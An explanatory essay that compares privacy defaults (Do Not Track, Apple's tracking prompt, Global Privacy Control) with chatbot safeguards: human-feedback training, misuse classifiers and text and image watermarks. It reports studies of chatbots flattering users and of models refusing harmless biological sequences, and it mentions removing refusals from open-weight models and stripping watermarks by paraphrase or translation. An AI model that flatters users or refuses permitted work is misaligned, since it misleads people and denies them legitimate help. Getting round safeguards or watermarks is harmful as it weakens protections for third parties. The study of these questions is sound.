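A browser with Do Not Track switched on added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent, including requests to the advertising companies whose code was on the page. The feature was easy to build, and every major browser eventually offered it. But W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final text from the web's main standards body, set no rules for what a company had to do when it received the signal.

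The Digital Advertising Alliance, an American industry body, said it had agreed at a White House event in February 2012 that its members would honour the Do Not Track signal as long as browsers did not send it by default (eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*). On 31 May Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. A Microsoft vice-president wrote that the company's customers should have an experience that is "private by default" (Silicon UK's *‘Do Not Track’ Set As Default For Internet Explorer 10*). In October the alliance replied that such a signal represented "browser-manufacturer choice" and that nobody would penalise companies for ignoring it (Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*).

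The alliance reasonably argued that if every copy of a browser sends the same signal, a website can't tell a person who objects to tracking from one who has never opened the settings. In its final text, the W3C also told general-purpose browsers to leave the signal off until the user chose. But the argument suited advertisers too. Suppose, for illustration, that a company earns half as much from a visitor it doesn't track. If 4 percent of visitors send the signal, honouring it costs 2 percent of revenue. If 60 percent send it, the cost is 30 percent. A company might keep a voluntary promise that costs it 2 percent of revenue, but it probably wouldn't keep one that costs 30 percent.

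Defaults spread HTTPS and WhatsApp's encryption because the companies that set them controlled enough of the system to make them work, whereas Microsoft controlled only the browser that sent the request not to be tracked.

Microsoft stopped turning on the Do Not Track signal by default in 2015, but most companies kept ignoring it, even from people who had turned it on themselves. On 17 January 2019, the W3C announced that it was closing the working group developing the standard because adoption had not progressed (Jia, 2019). The group saw no sign that browser makers or advertising companies planned to support the standard.

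### Apple's prompt

Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that apps could once read unless the owner changed a setting to stop them. An advertising company that received the same number from two apps could combine what the person did in both. Since April 2021, apps have had to show a prompt before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The choices are "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track", and the phone withholds the identifier unless the user picks "Allow". If an app breaks the rules, Apple can also remove it from the App Store, which in 2021 was the only ordinary way to install apps on an iPhone.

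Mobile-analytics firms estimated that between about a quarter and nearly half of people agreed to tracking, depending on which apps and users the firms counted. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cut its revenue that year by about $10 billion, roughly 8 percent of its 2021 revenue. Meta had campaigned against the prompt and had a reason to stress the damage, but even a fraction of that sum is probably more than it ever lost to Do Not Track.

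Tracking continued by other means. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Binns, 2022) compared two versions of 1,759 apps from the UK App Store, one from before iOS 14 and one updated for the new rules. Apple's block on the identifier worked, but the apps contained about as many tracking libraries (ready-made code for collecting data) as before. Many still gathered device details that together can identify a phone, a technique called fingerprinting. Some used a server to compute a shared identifier from such details, which breaks Apple's rules.

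Apple's technical control was therefore stronger than its ban on fingerprinting. An app can't read a number that the phone withholds. To enforce the ban, Apple has to catch the apps that break it, and the calculation can take place on servers that Apple can't inspect. As the label "Ask App Not to Track" suggests, users can only ask an app not to fingerprint them.

### When the gatekeeper has a stake

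Apple also sells advertising. Binns found that Apple did some tracking itself and that its rules exempted first-party tracking, in which a company uses data from its own apps and services. Rival developers argue that Apple used privacy to handicap them, and European competition authorities have partly agreed.

France fined Apple €150 million over the prompt in March 2025, and Italy fined it about €99 million that December. The French authority accepted the prompt's aim but objected to how Apple had implemented it. Both authorities complained that other developers had to show Apple's prompt and then their own request to satisfy privacy law, so users had to agree twice. *Apple is forced to stop favoring its own apps* (Chen, 2026) reports that the German authority found in August 2026 that the prompts favoured Apple's own apps. A £2 billion lawsuit on behalf of app developers followed in London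 in September. *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in which Apple replied that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers".

The reply is true in a narrow sense. Apple defines tracking as combining data from different companies, and it says it doesn't do that. But Apple wrote that definition, and it favors a company that owns the phone, the store and many of the apps. The rulings are about fairness to competitors and don't show that the prompt failed to protect users. A gatekeeper's rule can both reduce tracking and help the gatekeeper's own business, and the benefit to its business may be part of why Apple was willing to impose this one.

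A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser. A third-party cookie belongs to another company with code on the page, and that company can read the cookie on every other site that carries its code. Safari and Firefox were already blocking many third-party cookies when Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would stop supporting them within two years. Google postponed the date several times and gave up the plan in July 2024. In April 2025 it also dropped its fallback, a prompt asking users whether to allow these cookies.

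Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it had more to lose than Apple from removing cookies. It could also gain, because it learns a great deal about people from search, YouTube and their Google accounts, while many of its rivals depend on cookies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority feared that removing cookies would strengthen Google for this reason. In 2022 it accepted Google's binding promise not to remove them before dealing with the regulator's concerns.

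It is hard to know whether Google would have gone ahead with its plan if the regulator had let it. The regulator released Google from the promise in October 2025, but Google did not revive the plan and instead retired most of the tools it had built to replace cookies. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) tracked the use of these tools through weekly visits to 10,000 popular websites. Google had already told advertisers before October 2025 that cookies would stay, so its decision not to revive the plan is only weak evidence about what it would have done in 2022.

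### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request, where Do Not Track added "DNT: 1". The draft standard, W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), credits the Do Not Track group with many of its concepts. When one of the W3C's technical reviewers asked in October 2026 how the draft differed from Do Not Track, another answered that "this has a law that it is directly attached to", according to the minutes in W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026).

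The new request is also narrower. It asks companies not to sell or share personal data, which people have the right to demand under California's privacy law. A site can still record what visitors do on its own pages. The law applies to businesses with revenue of at least $25 million a year and to those that trade in personal data on a large scale. The state's rules, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) would amend, require a business to treat the signal as a valid opt-out without demanding extra information first. If the business recognises the visitor, for example because she has logged in, the opt-out covers her account as well as her browser.

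California's duty took effect in January 2021. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that several trackers of state laws count twelve states with such a duty, while others count eight or eleven.

Companies treat the same signal differently in different places, which is the best evidence that the law matters. According to Rijo's description of Google's documentation, Google shows only non-personalised advertisements to people who send the signal from states where the law applies. It extended this to Delaware and Oregon in November 2025. A browser in a state without such a law can send the same signal and not get this treatment. Amazon reported about 349.5 million opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with the signal on. Under Do Not Track, it could have ignored all of these requests. The total is slightly more than the population of the United States, so Amazon must be counting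 something other than people.

But companies don't always comply. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found that of 2,429 websites with an opt-out link in November 2022, only 212 also respected the signal. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested 7,896 popular websites from California addresses in late 2025. About a fifth of the sites used one of two industry formats for recording a visitor's choice. With the signal on, 46.6 percent of sites using the older format and 47.2 percent of those using the newer one recorded an opt-out. An earlier study put the figure for the newer format at 15 percent in April 2024. Progress on the older format is less clear because previous estimates ranged from 12.5 to 50 percent.

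A site that records a user's opt-out still has to pass it on, and many opt-outs are lost at this step. Even with the signal on, only 6.2 percent of the requests that reached Criteo, an advertising company, carried an opt-out in either format. Aziz and Wilson also counted tracking pixels, which are tiny images that report a visit to another company. With each of the several opt-out methods they tried, most sites loaded fewer pixels, but only 5 to 7 percent stopped loading them altogether. Advertisements vary from one visit to the next, so some of the decrease may be chance. Not every remaining pixel breaks the law, because a site may still send data to a company whose contract forbids it from using the data for its own purposes. Those contracts are private, so researchers can't check them.

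Visitors can check even less, so compliance is hidden from them. Since January 2026, California has required websites to display whether they have processed the signal, for instance with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". Visitors still have to trust the site to report this accurately. California's regulator, CalPrivacy, found that clicking "Decline All" on the website of Polaris, a vehicle maker, triggered a Meta tracking pixel. Polaris agreed to pay $910,986 in a settlement that also covered ignored browser signals (De La Torre, 2026, *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*).

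On 17 November 2026, CalPrivacy announced two more penalties in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Hertz paid $1.55 million to settle claims that included failing to process opt-out signals. Hertz takes in more than $8 billion a year, so the fine alone gave it little reason to comply. The other terms may matter more, because Hertz must now test its opt-outs every quarter and review each new tracking tool before adding it to its websites and apps. Filson, a clothing retailer, paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a fine in the millions. It also had to stop passing data from Californians' devices to advertising technology companies until it could certify that it followed the rules, which could easily cost a company that relies on targeted advertising more than the fine.

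These results don't show exactly how much the law achieved, because nobody measured compliance with Do Not Track in the same way. GPC may also have been easier to accept because it is a narrower request. But the difference between the two requests can't explain why Google treats people differently depending on their state, or why Hertz now has to test its opt-outs four times a year.

### A setting in every browser

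Companies can honour the signal only if browsers send it. Firefox and Brave have supported GPC for years, but people using Chrome or Edge had to install an extension. California's governor signed the Opt Me Out Act on 8 October 2025, after vetoing an earlier bill. The Act requires every desktop and mobile browser to offer, by 1 January 2027, a setting that sends an opt-out signal. The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure" (quoted in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation*, 2025). Browser makers that comply are not liable when websites ignore the signal, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Newsom Signs Browser Opt Out Signal Bill*.

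With less than a month to go, the big browser makers are at different stages. Microsoft began adding the setting to Edge in October 2026, starting in the United States, while Google was still testing it in an experimental version of Chrome (Marteklas, 2026, *Lepiej późno niż wcale?*). Apple included it in a test version of Safari in November. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, complained that Apple had put the checkbox under "Advanced", away from its own anti-tracking features. Users also have to turn it on themselves.

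The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicted that the law would help people across the country. Edge's release fits that prediction. Chrome's may not, because *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that the setting would probably appear only where required by law.

The Act requires a setting for sending the signal but lets the browser maker choose the default. If people use the setting as rarely as developers on GitHub used two-step login while it was optional, most will never send the signal. If many people send it, honouring it will cost advertising companies more, which is when the industry's promise on Do Not Track broke down. This time a company that stops honouring the signal risks a penalty, but as the cost of honouring it rises, the regulator will have to catch more of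 the companies that stop.

On 4 December 2026 the regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), also began the formal process of tightening its rules. The proposal would expressly name GPC as a signal that businesses must honour, and require them to act on it before they load tracking technology used to sell or share personal data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

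## Safeguards built into chatbots

Advertising companies mostly ignored requests not to track users until a law backed those requests. Training chatbots on human feedback came partly from safety research, but AI developers adopted it without a legal requirement because customers preferred the trained models. Filters that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon have less commercial appeal because they cost the developer money and mostly protect people who have never used the product.

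### Training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. With only this training, it is awkward to use because it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dealt with this in GPT-3.

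First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the model produced several answers to each prompt, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 so that its answers would score higher.

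OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising a text, though it was not significantly less biased. The training made it worse at some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". They removed most of this loss by mixing in more of the original text-prediction training.

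In the adoption model, *v* exceeded *c* even for the first adopter, because regardless of what its competitors did, a developer could please customers more with a language model less than a hundredth of the size. Other developers soon trained their chatbots in similar ways, and the better product was also more accurate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers its raters reward, so if raters like an answer because it flatters them, the model learns to flatter. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained GPT-3 to match the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

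### Flattery

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version endorsed harmful statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI withdrew the update the following week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update. In a follow-up quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that such behaviour problems should be "launch blocking" in future.

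So a developer can flatter too much for its own good. How much flattery users actually want is less clear, and the experiments disagree.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. Fortune (2026) described the version of the study later published in *Science* as a sign that developers have little incentive to change.

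The 13 percent is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would avoid a chatbot that scolded them, even if they didn't want flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a fairer comparison by including a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions, then choose one to continue with. The flattering version received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week study, users of the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world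 social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a later effect that a thumbs-up rating for a pleasant conversation doesn't record.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), by contrast, reports that a chatbot instructed to flatter users more was slightly less popular than an ordinary one. In the study, 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as how to invest money, with or without a chatbot's advice. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Users rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for the second difference is weak. The researchers also tested 102 other models from 17 companies. All favoured the user's leaning, with no upward trend after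 2024.

These results are compatible if people like a certain amount of flattery and companies already supply about that much, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. That amount need not be disastrous, since in their experiment even the ordinary chatbot's flattering advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, and it improved accuracy where there was a right answer. But they didn't test a chatbot that flattered less than the ordinary one, so their results don't show whether a company would lose customers by making its model less flattering. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests it would lose some, at least among people who want personal advice.

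Flattery is also partly hidden from users. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Someone who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion has no reason to look for a more honest chatbot.

Human raters may be less to blame than the GPT-4o episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

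The gap varied widely with the choice of raters, though. When users made unfounded claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A developer could therefore reduce flattery by choosing different raters, but the raters who most resemble its customers seem to reward flattery more.

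Personalisation had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Companies have commercial reasons to make chatbots remember their users, so flattery caused by personalisation may increase even if training improves.

### What a misuse filter costs

A safeguard is a measure in or around an AI model that makes it refuse, block or flag harmful use or behaviour. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also add a classifier, a separate program that labels text as harmful or harmless.

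*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team first wrote plain-language rules for what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. They then trained the classifiers on example requests and answers of both kinds, generated by a language model. One classifier checks each request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, repeatedly estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the harmful answers but also more of the harmless ones.

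In automated tests, Claude refused 14 percent of attempts to get round its safeguards without the classifiers and over 95 percent with them. Adding the classifiers increased computing by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Few customers would pay more for this protection, since most never ask about chemical weapons. Anthropic developed the classifiers to meet commitments in its own safety policy.

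The cost has since fallen sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system. The first check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power and reads the request and answer together. The first check needs little computing power and reuses calculations Claude already makes while writing its answer. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they trigger the second check, not a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month of traffic.

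A hypothetical developer might spend $100 million a year on answering requests and receive a billion harmless ones. The first system would cost it $23.7 million a year and wrongly refuse 3.8 million of those requests. The second would cost about $1 million and refuse 500,000. The underlying rates all come from Anthropic, which measured the two cost percentages on different models. Those percentages depend on how large the filter is relative to the model it guards, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of model alone.

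Wrong refusals also fall unevenly on users. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models handled biological sequences, some of which were toxins.

| Model | Toxins it refused to assess | Harmless sequences it refused to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

A biologist using Sonnet 5 could run into a refusal every few sequences even if the average customer never saw one. The study doesn't separate refusals by a filter from refusals by the model, so it can't show which caused the inconvenience. Much of that inconvenience looks avoidable, because Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 with less than a fifth as many wrong refusals. Haiku 4.5 inconvenienced almost nobody, but it also refused none of the toxins.

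Cheaper filters should spread further, because even a small worry about lawsuits or bad publicity can outweigh a 1 percent cost. They are also easy to deploy, since one company can switch a filter on for all its users, much as WhatsApp did with encryption. But a developer without those worries has no reason to pay even 1 percent when nearly all the benefit goes to outsiders. Customers with legitimate work in biology or chemistry may also move to a competitor that refuses less, as shoppers did when online stores added payment checks.

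### Who runs filters, and who can remove them

Anthropic has published the most useful figures on how much computing its filters require. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also described filters for biological and chemical requests, but did not publish comparable figures. It is therefore hard to say how thoroughly each company screens its 2026 models, or whether OpenAI and xAI have reduced the computing required as much as Anthropic has.

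These companies keep their main models on their own servers, so every request must pass through any filter they run. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, which anyone can download and run. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use the filter.

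A downloaded open-weight model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but the user controls the parameters and can remove those refusals with further training. The developer can't correct copies already downloaded. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, found that downloadable models generally lacked clear processes for ownership and repair. In the earlier cases, a protective default worked best when one company controlled the system and most users had no wish to change it. An open-weight model meets neither condition when the user wants help with something harmful.

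Legitimate users can have reasons to remove safeguards too. *GMP* (2026) tested how well models moderate online content, which means reading abusive posts and deciding which rules they break. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b did not respond to over 90 percent of the test items, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. The gpt-oss models usually returned a blank answer, and some blanks may have been technical faults. A company wanting a moderation tool would have to choose another model or weaken this one's safeguards.

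Open-weight models also limit what filters on other models can achieve. If Claude refuses a dangerous request that a downloadable model can answer equally well, Anthropic has borne the cost of the filter and third parties are hardly safer. The filter protects them most when no unfiltered model is as capable.

### Do better models become safer anyway?

If capable models were automatically safer, competition would take care of much of the problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to measure safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put each test on a common scale and calculated a capability score for each model *i*:

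capability of *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

Here *z* is the model's score on a test and *w* is the weight of that test. The researchers chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and this one number captured 71 percent of it. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. On every test below, a higher score means safer behaviour.

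| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
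| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked the models' capability. A company can raise these scores by building a more capable model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice. The paper recommends that safety researchers work on problems that greater capability won't solve.

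A more truthful model is arguably safer whatever made it truthful, and Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They object that such a benchmark does not reward developers for doing anything beyond ordinary development. Higher spending by the richest developers on both capability and safety training may explain part of the pattern, but not all of it, because TruthfulQA scores were also correlated with capability (at 70 percent) in models that had not yet had any chat training.

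Safety training can raise a score even when that score also rises with capability. InstructGPT, for example, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. But a correlation across models doesn't show how much of a particular improvement came from safety training and how much from capability.

The bottom of the table matters most for adoption. Developers will probably make models more truthful to win customers, but competition gives them less reason to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, since much of it is also useful biology. The need for misuse filters therefore grows as models improve. The sycophancy result may be out of date, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophancy did not worsen after 2024, although they measured it differently.

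### Safety in the model or in its surroundings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much against misuse. They use phishing as an example in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. A phishing email may simply mention a deadline and ask an employee to open a link. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

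They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where the harm occurs. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also think misuse is easier to detect afterwards than as each request arrives, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from the same account. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can do this, but one that has published the parameters can't.

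*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule, arguing that some protections belong in the model and others around it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, draw a similar distinction from engineering. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, while developers of large AI models typically look for dangers that don't depend on one application, such as help with making bombs.

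The disagreement is largest over biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the information is already online, that laboratory work is the hard part, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped. Sharma and colleagues reply to the first point that a novice needs reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row, which a capable model could supply but scattered web pages do not. Their argument has become stronger as models have improved since 2024.

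In the *BioFirewall* results, Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of harmless sequences, the kind of overreaction that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Opus 4.8 refused most toxins without refusing most biology. But a toxin's sequence is itself a warning sign, whereas a routine question about growing cells gives the model much less evidence of danger. Filters are therefore likely to work best on obviously dangerous requests and worst on ordinary steps in a harmful plan.

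If more of the protection has to come from outside the model, more organisations have to act, including many that had no part in creating the risk. Email providers already have a reason to stop phishing because it annoys their customers, but other organisations would bear costs that the AI developer had passed on to them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of these costs, but see no legal tool to make them do so. As a first step, they propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That duty would cover a company that rents out an open-weight model, but would be hard to enforce against someone running one on a private computer.

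## Watermarks and origin labels on AI-generated content

Some defences outside the model depend on recognising what the model produced. A social network can label a fake video of a politician, and a teacher can ask about a suspicious essay, only if they can tell AI was involved. AI developers can help by marking content when their models generate it. But the burden of marking falls on them, while most of the benefit goes to people who later see the content. Developers use two main techniques, often together: a signed record attached to the file and a hidden pattern in the content itself.

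### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group calls these records Content Credentials. When a program creates or edits an image, it adds a record to the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the image. The record lists the tool that made the image and any later edits. The program also adds a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. If someone has altered the image since, the fingerprint no longer matches.

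A valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't guarantee that the picture is genuine. Some cameras sign photographs as they take them. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one camera model after a user got it to sign an image from another source.

Records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading a file, resizing it or taking a screenshot can remove them. OpenAI had been attaching Content Credentials to its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, as a second layer. SynthID changes the pixels in ways people can't see but a detector can find. It carries less information than a signed record but survives more handling.

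### Hidden patterns in text

Text has no pixels, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. Adobe Experience League describes an early scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, based on the word before. The model then favours green words. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

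Suppose each list contains half the vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the rule will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If a text has 130 green words, then

*z* = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2,

meaning that the count is 4.2 standard deviations above what chance would give. Fewer than one in 50,000 human texts of that length would score so high.

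Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 26 of 40 words are green, the share is still 65 percent, but *z* is only 1.9, which about one in 25 human texts would reach. Editing also weakens the evidence, because replacing a word changes the lists for the next one. If an editor replaces a quarter of the 200 words at random, only 56 percent of neighbouring pairs (0.75 × 0.75) stay intact. The expected number of green words drops to about 117, and *z* drops to 2.4.

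Google's Gemini and Anthropic's newer Claude models use a different method, SynthID-Text, one of a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would do equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast", a model normally chooses between them with a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. The model doesn't favour either word overall, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match the key.

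A text watermark can't be added where only one word is correct. After "2 + 2 =", for example, the model has to write 4 with or without a watermark. Computer code and factual passages leave fewer choices of words than an essay does, so they carry a weaker watermark.

OpenAI has published figures for its watermarking method, textGrain. When set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts by mistake, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The detection rate for mathematics was substantially lower.

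A missing mark proves little, because the text may come from a person, a model with a different key, a model with no watermark, or a marked model whose output somebody has edited. OpenAI's public tool for images reports no conclusion when it finds no mark. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, lists easy ways to remove a text watermark, such as translating the text into French and back or having an open model paraphrase it. Marks are therefore best at identifying AI content from people who made no effort to hide its origin.

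### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that OpenAI had had a working text watermark for about two years but had not released it. Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In one, a worldwide survey, supporters of a tool for detecting AI text outnumbered opponents four to one. In the other, a survey of ChatGPT users, 69 percent thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't".

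OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting, such as a concern that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. TechSpot thought the 30 percent survey figure was the main reason, which is plausible but unproven. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, though even a third of that loss would have been serious for a company competing for users.

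In the survey question, the rival had no watermark, so a company should lose fewer customers as its competitors adopt watermarks too. If all companies started on the same date, they could avoid much of the loss. But each company could still win customers by dropping its watermark later, because a student or copywriter gains nothing from text that others can trace to a chatbot.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May 2024 that it was adding its SynthID watermark to text from the Gemini app and website, without waiting for its competitors. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Google's researchers tested the effect on quality by comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no statistically significant difference.

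That result is compatible with OpenAI's survey. Google's users rated answers, and the watermark did not make the answers noticeably worse, while OpenAI asked whether people would stay with a chatbot if others could identify its text. Google also had more to gain from marking, since it has to deal with AI-generated content in its search engine and on YouTube.

### How often viewers see a label

By 2026 most popular image and video generators marked their output. Google said in May that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten widely used tools and found a machine-readable signal in 15 of them (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Six of the tools used Content Credentials and three used SynthID.

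Camera and phone makers have started to sign real photographs as well. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phone has added them to pictures from its camera app since 2025. Signatures help news agencies prove where their pictures came from. Most people's photographs are still unsigned, so viewers can't treat a picture as suspect just because it lacks a signature.

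None of this helps ordinary viewers unless the platform reads the signal and displays a label. Two recent audits tested whether platforms do this by uploading AI-generated files and checking for automatic labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, conducted the first.

| Platform | Indicator (March 2026) | Rijsbosch and colleagues (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
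| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

In an earlier audit, from October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. The trend is probably upward, but it is less steep than the table suggests. Indicator used more than 200 files from three companies' tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues used at most 17 files per platform, from ten tools, so a few files could change their percentages a lot.

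Platforms still miss signals they have promised to read. TikTok says it detects Content Credentials, and in July 2026 it joined the C2PA's steering committee, according to Make Influence. Yet in September it failed to label an image and a video from OpenAI that carried Content Credentials. Meta's image generator writes a different kind of metadata. In March, Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of the generator's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

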